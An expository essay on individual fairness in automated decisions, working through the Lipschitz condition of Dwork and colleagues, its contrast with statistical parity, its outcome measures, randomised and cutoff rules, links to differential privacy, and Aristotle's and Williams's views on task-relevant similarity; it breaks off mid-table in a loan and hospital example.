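# Individual fairness: treating similar people similarly, and how similarity depends on the task

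## Why compare individuals and not only groups

Individual fairness requires that people who are similar for a task receive similar chances of each outcome. A task is a decision together with its purpose, such as admitting students or granting loans. The idea comes from research on discrimination in automated decisions, where the more common approach is to compare groups, for instance by comparing the acceptance rates of women and men. Individual fairness compares pairs of people instead. Dwork, Hardt and colleagues (2011) gave it its standard mathematical form in *Fairness Through Awareness*. They argued for it partly with examples in which two groups have equal results but some of their members are obviously treated unfairly.

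"Fairness Through Awareness" uses online advertising as its motivating example. In 2010 the *Wall Street Journal* reported that a tracking network sorted website visitors into 66 market segments by browsing history, location and shopping, and that Capital One used the segments to choose which credit cards to show them. The worry was steering, the illegal practice of guiding members of minorities towards worse credit offers, which an advertiser with such data can do without asking anyone's race.

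### One admissions round

Suppose a college has 1,000 applicants and 100 places. A classifier is any procedure that takes what the college knows about an applicant, such as grades and test scores, and assigns an outcome, here "admit" or "reject". It could be a trained computer model or a points table on paper. A classifier can also assign more than two outcomes, as with the 66 market segments.

Suppose also that 200 of the applicants belong to a protected group, defined for example by race or sex, that a rule against discrimination exists to protect. Call this group S and the other 800 applicants T. Statistical parity holds when each outcome goes to the two groups at equal rates. With 100 places, the college must admit 20 people from S and 80 from T, which is 10 per cent of each. Dwork and colleagues use a definition that allows some difference. With two outcomes, parity "up to bias ε" means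 that the two admission rates differ by at most ε. Admitting 18 from S (9 per cent) and 82 from T (10.25 per cent) would satisfy parity up to a bias of 0.0125.

Statistical parity is the simplest of the group fairness criteria, which compare averages between groups. Others compare mistakes, such as the share of capable applicants whom the college wrongly rejects in each group. According to Binns (2020), in *On the Apparent Conflict Between Individual and Group Fairness*, the earliest papers on fairness in machine learning, from the mid-2000s, relied on statistical parity. It is attractive partly because anyone can check it by counting. It also means that if S makes up 20 per cent of both the applicants and the admitted students, learning that somebody got in gives no clue to which group they came from.

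The definition of individual fairness concerns the *chances* of outcomes because ties can make equal outcomes impossible. Suppose two applicants have identical files and only one place is left. If the college may not use a lottery, one of them gets the place and nothing in the files can justify the difference. *Breaking Ties among Equals* (2024), an economics paper on allocating houses and other indivisible goods, treats equal treatment as unattainable in this setting and uses a weaker rule, under which a fixed order of priority decides between people with identical preferences. A coin toss would treat the applicants more equally, because each would have a chance of one half, even though one would still end up without a place. Dwork and colleagues therefore work with a randomised classifier, a decision procedure that gives each person a probability of each outcome.

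### Like cases alike

The idea behind individual fairness is at least as old as Aristotle, who writes in Book 5 of the *Nicomachean Ethics* that quarrels start when equals get unequal shares or unequals get equal ones. On his account, a distribution between two people is just when their shares are in the same ratio as their merit. Someone with twice the merit is due twice as much, and equal shares are just only when everyone is equal in the relevant respect.

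Philosophers usually shorten this to the maxim "treat like cases as like". Aristotle observed that everyone agrees shares should follow merit but people disagree about what merit is: supporters of democracy find it in free status, supporters of oligarchy in wealth or noble birth, and supporters of aristocracy in excellence. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Equality* (2001) accordingly treats the maxim as a schema that is empty until someone specifies which features make two cases alike. Critics have made the same objection to individual fairness.

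Read strictly, the maxim covers only identical cases. As Binns points out, a trained model generally gives identical outputs for identical inputs, so nearly any model meets this standard, including a grossly unfair one. To be useful, the maxim must also cover people who differ a little.

Economists ran into this problem with their own version of the maxim, the equal treatment of equals. In tax policy it is called horizontal equity, and it requires that two people who are equally well off before a reform be equally well off after it. Kaplow (1985) objected in *Horizontal Equity* that the rule applies only to precise equals, so it gives no guidance if no two people are exactly alike. The rule also has no degrees of violation, so a tiny difference in treatment between two equals breaks it as much as a huge one. Plotnick (1985) accepted the point about exact equals in *A Comparison of Measures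 of Horizontal Inequity*, quoting the economist Mervyn King's remark that in practice "no two individuals are ever identical".

Plotnick considered grouping similar people and treating them as equals, but thought the grouping would be arbitrary. He and King preferred to extend the principle to people's rank order, so that a reform is inequitable if it moves someone past a person who used to be ahead of them. Kaplow showed that this produces a strange result in King's index of inequity. In his example, a reform leaves one person, A, with twice the income of another, B. The index shows no inequity for either of them if A started one cent ahead of B, but 0.67 for each if A started one cent behind, on a scale with a maximum of 2 in the two-person case.

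Both versions have trouble because they draw a sharp line, one between equal and unequal people and the other between people who are ahead and people who are behind. The Lipschitz condition, the formal core of individual fairness, instead lets the permitted difference in treatment grow gradually with the difference between two people. The permitted difference never jumps abruptly, and nobody has to sort the population into groups of near-equals.

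### Leaving race and sex out of the data

Deleting race and sex from the data doesn't always stop a classifier from discriminating, although many people think it does. Dwork and colleagues call this approach "fairness through blindness". It fails when the remaining features carry the same information, a situation they call redundant encoding.

Suppose that 180 of the college's 200 applicants from S live in the north of the city, along with 120 of the 800 from T, and that the college rejects everyone with a northern postcode. The college has no record of group membership, but its rule excludes 90 per cent of S and 15 per cent of T. If it then fills its 100 places by lottery from the remaining 700 applicants, it will admit about 3 from S and 97 from T, or 1.4 per cent of one group and 12.1 per cent of the other. When lenders reject applicants from neighbourhoods whose residents are poor or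 mostly people of colour, it is called redlining.

Postcodes are a well-known clue to group membership, but less obvious data can also reveal it. Dwork and colleagues cite an informal study of Facebook which found that the stated preferences of a man's male friends were enough to predict whether he was gay, so deleting his own stated preference would have hidden very little. A classifier with months or years of someone's online activity may detect group membership from a pattern that no one, including its designers, has noticed.

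Whether a feature is a stand-in for sex or a legitimate qualification can also be unclear. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Algorithmic Fairness* takes an example from Lily Hu and Issa Kohler-Hausmann, in which an algorithm learns that a mathematics degree predicts success as a programmer. Mathematics is plausibly relevant to programming, but if schools and families steer men towards it and women away from it, preferring mathematics graduates also means, to a fair extent, preferring men.

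The field's best-known dispute is about COMPAS, a tool that American courts use to estimate whether a defendant will reoffend. COMPAS does not take race as an input, but in 2016 the news site ProPublica reported that it wrongly flagged Black defendants as future criminals at almost twice the rate of white defendants. Leaving race out therefore does not guarantee equal results. The disparity doesn't prove that the COMPAS questionnaire encodes race, because the two groups' recorded rates of reoffending differ. When those rates differ, any imperfect tool whose scores are equally predictive for both groups will make unequal errors.

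### Parity kept, people wronged

If hiding group membership doesn't work, an alternative is statistical parity, which requires equal rates across groups. It would have caught the postcode rule, because 1.4 and 12.1 per cent are far apart. Dwork and colleagues acknowledge this advantage over hiding group membership, but describe three cases in which parity holds and the decision is still clearly unfair. They give no figures, but the 1,000 applicants are enough to work out each case.

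**Reduced utility.** Suppose that in the culture of S the most talented pupils study engineering and the less talented study economics, while in the culture of T the reverse is true. A college wants the most talented applicants but knows only the customs of T, so it treats a background in economics as a sign of talent. It admits the 80 economists from T, who are the best of their group, and the 20 economists from S, who are not, and rejects the 20 gifted engineers from S. Both groups have an admission rate of 10 per cent, but the college has wasted a fifth of its places, hence the name of the case. The error comes not from malice but from *ignoring* who belongs to S. The same background indicates different things in the two groups, and a procedure blind to group membership cannot correct for that.

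Group parity permits a self-fulfilling prophecy. Suppose that a quarter of each group can do the coursework, 50 of the 200 applicants from S and 200 of the 800 from T. A hostile college admits 80 capable people from T and fills its 20 places for S with people it expects to fail. They do fail, and the college cites their record as a reason to stop admitting people from S. The college satisfied parity because it admitted 10 per cent of each group, but capable applicants from T had a 40 per cent chance of admission (80 places among 200 people), while those from S had none.

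A college can do similar damage through laziness. If it chooses carefully from T but draws its 20 from S at random, about 5 of those 20 will be capable, compared with all 80 from T. S then builds up a bad record without anyone intending it. A capable applicant from S has a 10 per cent chance of admission, the same as an incapable one. Dwork and colleagues report hearing of something similar in hiring, where auditors check that certain firms interview enough minority candidates, but the firms take less care to invite the strongest.

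**Subset targeting.** Parity for S does not guarantee parity for subgroups of S. Suppose half of each group are women, with 100 women in S and 400 in T. The college admits 20 men and no women from S, and 30 men and 50 women from T. The admission rate is 10 per cent for both S and T. It is also 10 per cent for both women and men, since the college admits 50 of the 500 applicants of each sex. An auditor who checks race and sex separately will find nothing wrong, even though the college admitted no women from S. Binns reports that this is called "fairness gerrymandering".

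Dwork and colleagues give the example of an advertisement. The advertiser shows it to members of group S who are likely to want the product and members of group T who are very unlikely to, so people in T who would have wanted the product never hear of it. If 20 of the 200 people in S and 80 of the 800 in T see the advertisement, exposure is equal at 10 per cent. But if 15 of the 20 click and only 4 of the 80 do, S supplies 15 of the 19 clicks while making up a fifth of the population.

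Defenders of group fairness can answer some of these objections. The three cases count against using statistical parity alone, and other group criteria do better. A criterion that compares how often the college rejects capable applicants from each group would immediately expose the self-fulfilling prophecy. An auditor can counter subset targeting by demanding parity for smaller groups, such as the women of S. These replies are reasonable, and the cases don't show that group comparisons are useless.

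Both replies lead towards comparing individuals, though. Comparing the capable members of S with the capable members of T requires deciding what makes two applicants equally capable *for this college's purpose*, which can't be decided from the group labels. Dividing the groups further also leaves too few people in each subgroup. Ten yes-or-no characteristics produce 1,024 possible combinations, more than the college has applicants, and Binns notes that methods which test every subgroup scale badly and may fit chance patterns in the data.

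In the college's cases, one person could make the complaint by comparing themselves with another. The gifted engineer from S can point to an equally gifted economist from T who was sure of a place. Dwork and colleagues answer that a classifier should treat two people similarly whenever they are similar for the task at hand. Fleisher (2021), in *What's Fair about Individual Fairness*, calls this informal principle "similar treatment". To apply it, a college would need a way to measure both how similar two applicants are and how similarly they are treated.

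## The formal condition on how differently two people may be treated

Dwork and colleagues turn similar treatment into one inequality with five ingredients. V is the set of people to classify, such as the college's 1,000 applicants, and A is the set of possible outcomes. M is the randomised classifier, and M(x) is the list of chances it gives person x. The similarity metric d gives every pair of people a number for how far apart they are for the task, with 0 meaning alike. The outcome distance D gives a number for how far apart two people's chances are. The Lipschitz condition requires, for every pair x and y in V, that

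D(M(x), M(y)) ≤ d(x, y).

Two people's chances of an outcome may differ by no more than the distance between the two people, as measured for the task. This is a Lipschitz condition, named after the mathematician Rudolf Lipschitz. Such a condition limits the change in a function's output to a fixed multiple of the change in its input, and here the multiple is 1.

Fleisher gives an example with two college applicants who have similar grades and test scores and come from the same school. One has a less wealthy family, but the metric excludes wealth as irrelevant to admission, so the distance between them is d = 0.01. An algorithm trained on past admissions gives the richer applicant a 0.9 chance of admission and the poorer one 0.7. The outcome distance is 0.2, twenty times what the condition allows.

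The condition limits how differently a classifier may treat similar people, but it doesn't require the classifier to treat different people differently. A classifier that gives everyone the same chances therefore satisfies the condition for any d, even if it treats everyone badly.

### Two ways to measure a gap in chances

Dwork and colleagues offer two choices for D. The first is total variation distance, also called statistical distance. For two lists of probabilities P and Q it is

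D(P, Q) = ½ Σ |P(a) − Q(a)|, summing over every outcome a in A.

Suppose the college adds a waiting list. One applicant has a 0.5 chance of admission, a 0.3 chance of the waiting list and a 0.2 chance of rejection. Another has chances of 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3. The gaps are 0.1, 0 and 0.1, and the total variation is half their sum, or 0.1. The formula halves the sum because any probability missing from one outcome appears in another, so the full sum would count it twice. With only admission and rejection, total variation is the difference between the two applicants' chances of admission.

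The second choice compares ratios:

D∞(P, Q) = the largest value, over all outcomes a, of ln(max{P(a)/Q(a), Q(a)/P(a)}).

The two measures differ most when probabilities are small. If one pair of applicants has admission chances of 51 and 50 per cent and another pair has chances of 2 and 1 per cent, total variation is 0.01 for both pairs. D∞ is about 0.02 for the first pair but 0.69 for the second, because one applicant in that pair is twice as likely to be admitted as the other.

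Total variation and D∞ also need different scales for d. Total variation never exceeds 1, so d has to run from near 0 for very similar people to near 1 for very dissimilar ones, which Dwork and colleagues count as a weakness. At a distance of 1, the condition sets no limit on how differently two people may be treated. D∞ has no upper limit, so d needn't have one either. Under D∞, a distance of d lets the chance of any outcome differ by a factor of up to e^d, which is about 1.1 when d is 0.1 and about 148 when d is 5.

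D∞ is the stricter of the two because total variation is never larger than D∞. A classifier that meets the condition under D∞ therefore also meets it under total variation with the same d. D∞ is also infinite when an outcome is possible for one person and impossible for another, so if all the distances are finite, any outcome possible for one person must have a nonzero probability, however small, for everyone. Total variation suits a task where some people should be certain of a place and others certain of rejection, while D∞ suits one where doubling a small chance matters, as it might when choosing whom to investigate for fraud.

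Neither measure depends on how similar the *outcomes* are. If the college is certain to give one student a grant of £1,000 and another a grant of £1,010, total variation is 1, the same as if the second student were certain to get nothing.

### Distances that have to add up

Dwork and colleagues call d a metric, but say in a footnote that the definition needs only three properties: distances are never negative, d(x, y) equals d(y, x), and everyone is at distance 0 from themselves. In mathematics, a metric must also have two other properties. Distinct points must be more than 0 apart, which would be inconvenient here because two applicants can have identical files. A metric must also satisfy the triangle inequality, d(x, z) ≤ d(x, y) + d(y, z), which means the distance from x to z is never longer than the route through a third person y.

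Several of their later proofs do use the triangle inequality, including the theorem that connects the condition to statistical parity. Fleisher notes that most subsequent work also assumes a full metric, though Bechavod, Jung and Wu need only a function with numerical values.

A metric d that violates the triangle inequality is misleading even where no proof depends on the inequality. Suppose d(a, b) = 0.1 and d(b, c) = 0.3, but a regulator sets d(a, c) = 0.9 because a and c seem to have little in common. The chances of a and b may differ by at most 0.1, and those of b and c by at most 0.3. Differences in chances satisfy the triangle inequality whether or not d does, so the chances of a and c can differ by at most 0.4. The regulator's 0.9 has no effect, but a reader could mistake it for permission to treat a and c very differently.

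### The best rule the condition allows

Many classifiers satisfy the condition for any given metric, and which one a decision maker wants depends on its aims. Dwork and colleagues represent those aims by a loss function L(x, a), the cost to the decision maker of giving outcome a to person x. A gain counts as a negative cost. The decision maker then solves this problem:

- choose M to minimise the expected loss, averaged over everyone in V,
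- subject to D(M(x), M(y)) ≤ d(x, y) for every pair of people,
- with the probabilities in each M(x) at least 0 and adding up to 1.

This is a linear program because the quantity to minimise and the constraints are linear in the unknown probabilities. The constraint under D∞ contains a logarithm, but taking exponentials turns it into the linear requirement that x's chance of an outcome be at most e^d(x, y) times y's, where e^d(x, y) is a fixed number once the metric is chosen. Standard methods solve linear programs in time that grows polynomially with the number of people and outcomes. The program can still be large, because 1,000 applicants form 499,500 pairs, each with its own constraints.

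The problem can be solved by hand for three applicants, a, b and c. Let d(a, b) = 0.1, d(b, c) = 0.3 and d(a, c) = 0.4, with total variation as the distance between outcome distributions. The college gains 2 units of value by accepting a, loses 1 by accepting b and loses 2 by accepting c.

| Applicant | Value of accepting | Chance without the condition | Chance under the condition |
|---|---|---|---|
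| a | +2 | 1 | 0.4 |
| b | −1 | 0 | 0.3 |
| c | −2 | 0 | 0 |
| Expected value | | 2 | 0.5 |

Without the condition, the college accepts a and rejects the others. To find its best choice under the condition, we can start with everyone's chance at 0 and raise a's. Until a's chance reaches 0.1, the others can stay at 0, and each extra unit of probability for a is worth 2. Beyond 0.1, b's chance must rise along with a's, so the net gain falls to 2 − 1 = 1 per unit. Beyond 0.4, c's chance must rise too, and each further unit brings 2 − 1 − 2 = −1. The college therefore stops at 0.4 for a, which puts b at 0.3 and c at 0. Its expected value is 0.4 × 2 − 0.3 × 1 = 0.5, a quarter of the 2 it would get without the condition.

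Another college could use the same metric and want the opposite. If accepting a, b and c is worth -2, -1 and 2 respectively, the best chances of acceptance are 0 for a, 0.1 for b and 0.4 for c, with an expected value of 0.7. Dwork and colleagues make the same point about credit. A metric for how similar people are in creditworthiness doesn't determine whether an advertiser should look for good credit or bad.

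Neither college has a limit on places in this example. A college that must fill exactly 100 places could require the admission chances to sum to 100, which is also a linear constraint.

Dwork and colleagues don't trust the decision maker to solve the problem honestly. In their advertising example, the credit card company, which they call the vendor, supplies only the loss function. The tracking network holds the data and classifies people, so the vendor can express any preference but can't have people treated very differently if the metric places them close together.

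### Why a sharp cutoff breaks the condition

Most real admissions rules are cutoffs. Suppose the college admits everyone who scores at least 70 out of 100. An applicant with 70 is certain to be admitted and an applicant with 69 is certain to be rejected, so the total variation distance between their outcomes is 1. The condition allows this only if the distance d between the two applicants is as large as it can be for any pair. Without randomness, every admitted applicant must be at least 1 away from every rejected one, which is impossible if the applicants' scores are spread closely along the scale.

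The college can solve this by giving applicants chances of admission that rise gradually with their scores. Suppose d is the difference between two applicants' scores divided by 20, up to a maximum of 1. The college can then give applicants with 60 or less no chance, admit everyone with 80 or more, and raise the chance by 0.05 for each point in between. Applicants with 69 and 70 then have chances of 0.45 and 0.5, and the difference of 0.05 equals d.

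Adding randomness isn't enough by itself to satisfy the condition. Some methods for equalising error rates between groups use fixed randomisation, which gives everyone in a band of scores the same chance. If the college gives all applicants between 60 and 80 a chance of one half, the single jump of 1 becomes two jumps of 0.5. *Equalised Odds is not Equal Individual Odds* (2023) shows that these jumps must violate the condition at the edges of the band when the underlying score satisfies it. Within the band, a higher score doesn't improve an applicant's chance, although people generally expect it to.

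The problem remains when applicants can respond to the cutoff. Zuo and Khalili (2026), in *Individual Fairness In Strategic Classification*, study people who can improve their features and will do so whenever the benefit is worth the effort. Suppose applicants find it worthwhile to gain up to 5 points. With a cutoff of 70, everyone between 65 and 70 works their way up to 70 and gets in, while someone just below 65 doesn't try and is rejected. The effective cutoff has moved to 65 but is still sharp. Effort now jumps there too, because the applicant at 65 puts in the full effort and the one just below puts in none.

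Zuo and Khalili prove that, for scores that always respond to a change in a person's features, a fixed cutoff in the middle of the range violates the condition for both outcomes and costs. This holds even if the condition lets two people's chances differ by any fixed multiple of the distance between them, however large. A randomly drawn cutoff can satisfy the condition if its probability is not too concentrated anywhere in the range. The chance that the cutoff falls between two applicants' scores is then at most a fixed multiple of the gap between them. To find the most accurate such rule, Zuo and Khalili divide the range of possible cutoffs into bins and use a linear program to assign a probability to each.

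### The objection from age limits

Some sharp cutoffs seem acceptable, and this has led to an objection to the principle itself. *Should Like Cases Be Decided Alike?* (Johnson 2018), a working paper that Fleisher credits to Benjamin Johnson and Richard Jordan, translates the maxim into mathematics and concludes that as a theoretical principle it is "always either unhelpful or pernicious". By Fleisher's account, the two use a distance metric much like the one in individual fairness and point out that the maxim then forbids sharp limits such as a minimum driving age. Versions of the maxim without a metric allow these limits but are too weak to promote justice.

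Suppose the driving age is 17 and d places two people born a day apart at a distance of 0.001. The chance of being allowed to drive can then rise by at most 0.001 per day of age, so going from 0 to 1 takes at least 1,000 days, or nearly three years. If the state gives only yes-or-no answers, any two people born a day apart must get the same answer, and applying this to each successive pair gives toddlers and adults the same right to drive.

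In the published version, *Should Like Cases be Decided Alike?*, Johnson and Jordan (2025) argue mainly that the maxim settles far more cases than anyone would want, and in ways that most philosophers and legal theorists would reject. They no longer present it as possibly empty, since they derive from it both Aristotle's rule that shares should be proportional to merit and Ronald Dworkin's principle of integrity in law.

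Randomising who gets a licence is a weak solution here. A lottery for 16-year-olds would be absurd, since driving licences aren't scarce and a police officer needs to be able to tell from a date of birth who may drive. Learner and restricted licences don't make the change gradual in the formal sense, because the condition treats them as different outcomes. Giving one person a learner licence with certainty and another a full licence with certainty puts their treatment at the maximum distance apart. Defining d so that people on either side of their 17th birthday are far apart doesn't help either, because the rule would then pass only by being written into the metric.

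Looking at whole lives is more promising. Everybody is 16 for a year and then 17, so if the outcome is the age at which a person may start to drive, everyone has the same outcome. This reply works for age limits that stay fixed over time, but not for the college's cutoff, because an applicant who scores 69 doesn't automatically score 70 the year after.

One can also admit that the cutoff is slightly unfair and defend it anyway. Berg's *Bright Lines in Juvenile Justice* describes the United States Supreme Court's age limits on punishing juveniles as bright-line rules that use age as an imperfect proxy for culpability. Under these rules, some juveniles are certain to receive less punishment than they deserve. A legislator can accept such errors because the rule is simple to apply and hard to abuse. On this view, violating the Lipschitz condition is unfair, but other considerations can outweigh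 that unfairness. Johnson and Jordan's objection still succeeds against anyone who wants the condition to govern every decision.

### When two equals enter a lottery and one loses

Deciding by chance is better suited to scarce places, but it can still give similar people different results. Suppose two applicants have nearly identical files, and their chances of admission are 0.50 and 0.49. If the college draws separately for each of them, there is a probability of one half that one gets in and the other doesn't, even though the condition holds. Wu, Chen and Liu (2022), in *Metric-Fair Classifier Derandomization*, add that a randomised classifier may even give the same person different answers on different days.

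Economists would call the condition an ex-ante standard because it judges people's chances before the draw. An ex-post standard judges every result the draw could produce. *Randomized Online Fair Division* (2026) shows how much the two can differ when goods arrive one at a time and must be given out immediately. Giving each good to each of n people with probability 1/n is exactly fair ex ante, because nobody expects to prefer another person's share. But if a random procedure can guarantee some level of fairness in *every* possible result, a procedure without randomness can guarantee the same level, at least when the sequence of goods doesn't react to earlier draws. So if a lottery makes an allocation fairer, it must be because chances matter in their own right.

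The philosopher John Broome argues that a person has a claim to a good when fairness requires that they receive it, and that the claim doesn't vanish because someone else's is stronger. A chance at the good gives the person a "surrogate satisfaction", the next best thing to the good itself. If equal claims call for equal chances, Broome thinks it implausible that a slightly weaker claim should bring no chance at all. *Scarce Resource Allocations That Rely On Machine Learning Should Be Randomized* (Jain, Creel and Wilson, 2024) applies his theory to algorithms and illustrates it with one kidney and two patients whose survival probabilities are 0.51 and 0.49. A rule that always picks the top candidate gives the second patient no chance at the kidney because of a difference of 0.02.

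This is close to the reasoning behind the Lipschitz condition, but not the same. As Jain and colleagues formalise it, Broome's theory requires that a stronger claim have a greater chance and that every claim have some chance. A lottery that gave the two kidney patients chances of 0.99 and 0.01 would meet both requirements. It would violate the Lipschitz condition if d were the difference in survival probability, because the chances could then differ by no more than 0.02. A coin toss satisfies the Lipschitz condition but not Broome's first requirement.

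Brad Hooker objected to Broome that weighted lotteries can produce very unfair results when claims are very unequal, such as when a patient who would lose only a finger without a medicine wins it over one who would die. The Lipschitz condition with total variation avoids this because the two patients can be at distance 1, in which case the hospital may simply treat the dying one. Under D∞ the other patient must keep some chance, though at a distance of 10 it could be about 22,000 times smaller than the dying patient's.

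Jain and colleagues respond to Hooker by holding the lottery only near the cutoff. They tested this on Swiss unemployment records, using a programme that has room for a quarter of the people and is meant for those who would otherwise stay out of work for at least a year. Half the places go to the eighth of people with the highest predicted risk, and the rest are drawn by lot from the next quarter. This reduced the share of places that went to the people the programme was meant for by only 0.8 per cent. A person's chance of a place still jumps from zero to about a half at the lower edge of the lottery band, and from about a half to certainty at the upper edge. To satisfy the Lipschitz condition, the chance would have to rise gradually across the band.

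Wu and colleagues handle the two applicants with chances of 0.50 and 0.49 more directly. The college draws a single number between 0 and 1 and admits everyone whose chance is at least that number. The two applicants get different results only if the number falls between 0.49 and 0.50, which has a probability of 0.01 instead of one half. If the college keeps the number, a person who applies again with the same file gets the same result. Wu and colleagues prove that this method preserves the condition perfectly on average over the draw, whereas a method that in effect draws a separate number for each person can be almost as unfair as tossing a coin for everyone.

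The drawback of using a single number is that it ties everyone's outcomes together. If all 1,000 applicants have a chance of 0.1, the college admits all of them with probability 0.1 and none with probability 0.9. Separate draws would admit about 100, usually give or take 10 or so. As a compromise, Wu and colleagues propose sorting people into buckets, so that similar people usually share a bucket, and giving each bucket its own threshold. The number admitted then varies much less, but the permitted difference in treatment grows from d to about 1.5 times d plus a small constant. This works only for metrics that allow a suitable sorting. Wu and colleagues also show that when people's features vary continuously, no finite collection of fixed rules can meet the condition exactly. If the college draws its number to three decimal places, a discrepancy of about 0.001 will remain.

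None of this consoles an applicant at 0.49 who is rejected because the randomly drawn cutoff is 0.495. They had almost the same chance as the winner but still lost to a sharp cutoff. However, any rule that fills scarce places will disappoint someone in this position, and a fixed cutoff would have given this applicant no chance.

Another objection to lotteries is that they ignore information already available. *Active Fairness in Algorithmic Decision Making* (Noriega-Campero, Bakker and colleagues, 2018) collects this and other objections to methods that randomise some people's results to equalise errors between groups. Such methods harm people at random instead of those whose predictions are least certain. They can also equalise errors by making results worse for one group without improving them for the other. Noriega-Campero and colleagues propose gathering more information on the people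 who are hard to classify, much as a hospital orders further tests until it is confident of a diagnosis.

These criticisms apply only partly to the Lipschitz condition, because it bases people's chances on the metric rather than on matching error rates. But the college with three applicants knows that a is worth 2 and c is worth −2, and the condition lets it act on only part of that knowledge. More information would help only if it showed that a and b are less alike than they seemed.

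### Privacy, and what happens after the draw

The Lipschitz condition generalises differential privacy, a standard for publishing statistics that Dwork had helped to develop a few years earlier. Suppose an analyst asks how many people in a medical database have diabetes. If the analyst already knows the diagnosis of everyone but one person, an exact answer reveals that person's diagnosis. A differentially private database adds random noise to its answers, so that adding or removing any one person's record changes the probability of every answer by a factor of at most e^ε, where a smaller ε means that an answer reveals less.

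Dwork and colleagues show that differential privacy is the Lipschitz condition with databases in place of people and answers in place of outcomes. The outcome distance is D∞, and the distance between two databases is ε times the number of records that appear in one but not the other. With ε at 0.1, databases that differ by one record must give each answer with probabilities within a factor of 1.11 of each other, and for ten records the factor is 2.72. An analyst who sees the answer shouldn't be able to tell which of two similar databases produced it, just as someone who sees how the college treats an applicant shouldn't be able to tell which of two similar applicants it was.

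As in differential privacy, later processing of the outcomes can't break the condition. Suppose the tracking network assigns people to its 66 market segments with a classifier that satisfies the condition, and the credit card company then chooses a card for each segment. The choice of card also satisfies the condition under any rule, even a random one, because the company sees only the segment. If two people's chances of each segment are within a factor of e^d, their chances of each card are too, because each card's probability is a weighted sum of the segment probabilities, with the same weights for both people. Total variation also has this property, because merging or shuffling outcomes can shrink the gap between two lists of probabilities but never widen it. The guarantee no longer holds if the company uses anything besides the segment, such as the customer's name or postcode.

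Privacy research also supplies a shortcut for large populations. The linear program finds the best fair classifier, but it has a constraint for every pair of people and gives no general idea of how good that classifier will be. Dwork and colleagues turn to the exponential mechanism, which Frank McSherry and Kunal Talwar introduced for private data analysis in 2007. In its simplest form, where the outcomes are people, the mechanism replaces each person x with a stand-in y, chosen with probability proportional to e^(−d(x, y)). The decision maker then deals with y. People closer to x are more likely to be chosen, and each additional unit of distance reduces the weight to about 37 per cent of its previous value. The loss is the distance between a person and their stand-in.

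Dwork and colleagues state that this mechanism satisfies the condition under D∞, but with these weights it doesn't always. The probabilities have to add up to 1, so the mechanism divides each weight by a total that also varies from person to person. Suppose ten people are exactly alike and an eleventh is at distance 1 from all of them. The mechanism picks the eleventh as their own stand-in with probability 0.214, and as the stand-in for any given one of the ten with probability 0.035. The ratio is 6.0, which exceeds the condition's limit of 2.72. These weights guarantee only that the outcome distance is at most 2d. Using e^(−d/2) instead restores the limit of d and changes the results below only by constant factors.

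How much the mechanism loses depends on the doubling dimension of the metric. A ball is the set of all people within some distance of a given person, and the doubling dimension is the smallest k for which any ball can be covered by 2^k balls of half its radius. For people spread along a single scale, such as a credit score, k is 1, because two half-length intervals cover an interval. The dimension rises as people can differ in more independent ways.

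Dwork and colleagues prove that if k is fixed and no two people are too close together, the average distance between a person and their stand-in stays below a constant, however many people there are. The number of people within distance r of someone grows only like a power of r, while the weights shrink exponentially, so the combined probability of all distant stand-ins is small. Where people are too close together, the mechanism can treat near-identical ones as a single person, which introduces a small additive error in the condition. The bound on the constant rises steeply with k. It is 2^O(k) × (k′ + 2)!, where k′ is at most a fixed multiple of k. The factorial is 24 when k′ is 2 and about 479 million when k′ is 10.

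Part of this growth is unavoidable. Dwork and colleagues also construct populations of doubling dimension proportional to k in which every classifier that satisfies the condition under D∞ has an average loss of at least a constant times k. In these populations, around 4^k people who are well separated from one another lie within distance k of a typical person x. If most of them had stand-ins nearby, the condition would force x to have a chance of at least about e^(−k) of a stand-in near each one. For large k those chances would add up to more than 1, which is impossible. A wide gap remains between this linear lower bound and the factorial upper bound, and the paper leaves open whether the upper bound can be improved.

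## What it means to be similar for a task

The Lipschitz condition can be applied with any distance d, including one that compares applicants by height. It protects people only if d measures the right differences, which Dwork and colleagues take to be those that matter for the task.

### Flutes and medicine

In Book 3 of *Politics*, Aristotle returns to the dispute over what makes people equal and asks, "equality or inequality of what?" If every kind of superiority gave a claim to public office, a good complexion or height would give one too. As a counterexample, he considers flute players who are equally skilled. The well-born among them have no claim to better flutes, because they won't play any better. The best player should have the best flute even if the others surpass him in birth and beauty by more than he surpasses them in playing.

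This rules out trade-offs. Aristotle argues that if height could be weighed against wealth or freedom, some amount of height would equal some amount of virtue and every good would be comparable with every other, which he thinks is impossible. A similarity metric for handing out flutes would therefore assign zero weight to birth and beauty. Wealth and birth would count if they contributed to good playing, but he says they don't. A rich family can pay for lessons, but the lessons matter only if they improve how well the person plays.

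The same chapter shows how much judgments of similarity depend on what we take the purpose to be. Speed wins prizes in athletic contests but gives no claim to political office. Aristotle thinks noble birth, free status and wealth do give a reasonable claim, because a state needs free men and taxpayers as well as justice and courage. Most modern readers would reject that conclusion, though he reached it by the same method that gave him the right answer about flutes.

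*The Idea of Equality* (Williams 2005, first published in 1962) applies similar reasoning to medicine. Williams holds that, preventive medicine aside, the proper ground for distributing medical care is ill health, and calls this a necessary truth. Where treatment costs money, people with the same illness get different treatment depending on their wealth, which he calls an "irrational state of affairs". He argues that ill health must determine who actually gets treated, even if the poor already have a right to treatment on paper. In terms of individual fairness, a rich patient and a poor patient with the same illness are at distance 0 for medical care, so they must have the same chance of receiving it.

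Lecture notes from MIT break the argument into steps: our reasons for distributing a good should reflect our reasons for providing it; we provide healthcare because it makes sick people well; so healthcare should go to those who need it. The notes report a worry, partly due to the philosopher Robert Nozick, that need is only one reason for providing care. Nozick asked why a barber who cuts hair to pay for his studies shouldn't serve whoever tips best. A doctor, a patient and a health ministry can also have different purposes for medical care, so someone has to choose among them to define a similarity metric for it.

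Williams thought merit was a harder case than need. His example is the British public schools, which are private and expensive. If a critic says that places should go to the most promising children, a defender might answer that these schools exist to maintain a tradition of leadership, and that children of former pupils are the best people to maintain it. Williams observes that such a dispute about merit must also be a dispute about what kind of good the education is. He adds that education could rationally serve only a limited number of purposes, so not every characteristic can count as merit.

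### One pair, two tasks

Suppose Ana and Ben each apply for a loan, and on the same day each arrives at a hospital that is short of beds.

| | Ana | Ben | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Debt payments as a share of income | 20% | 22% | 2 points |
| Missed payments in two years | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Blood oxygen | 84% | 98% | 14 points |
| Breaths per minute | 32 | 16 | 16 |

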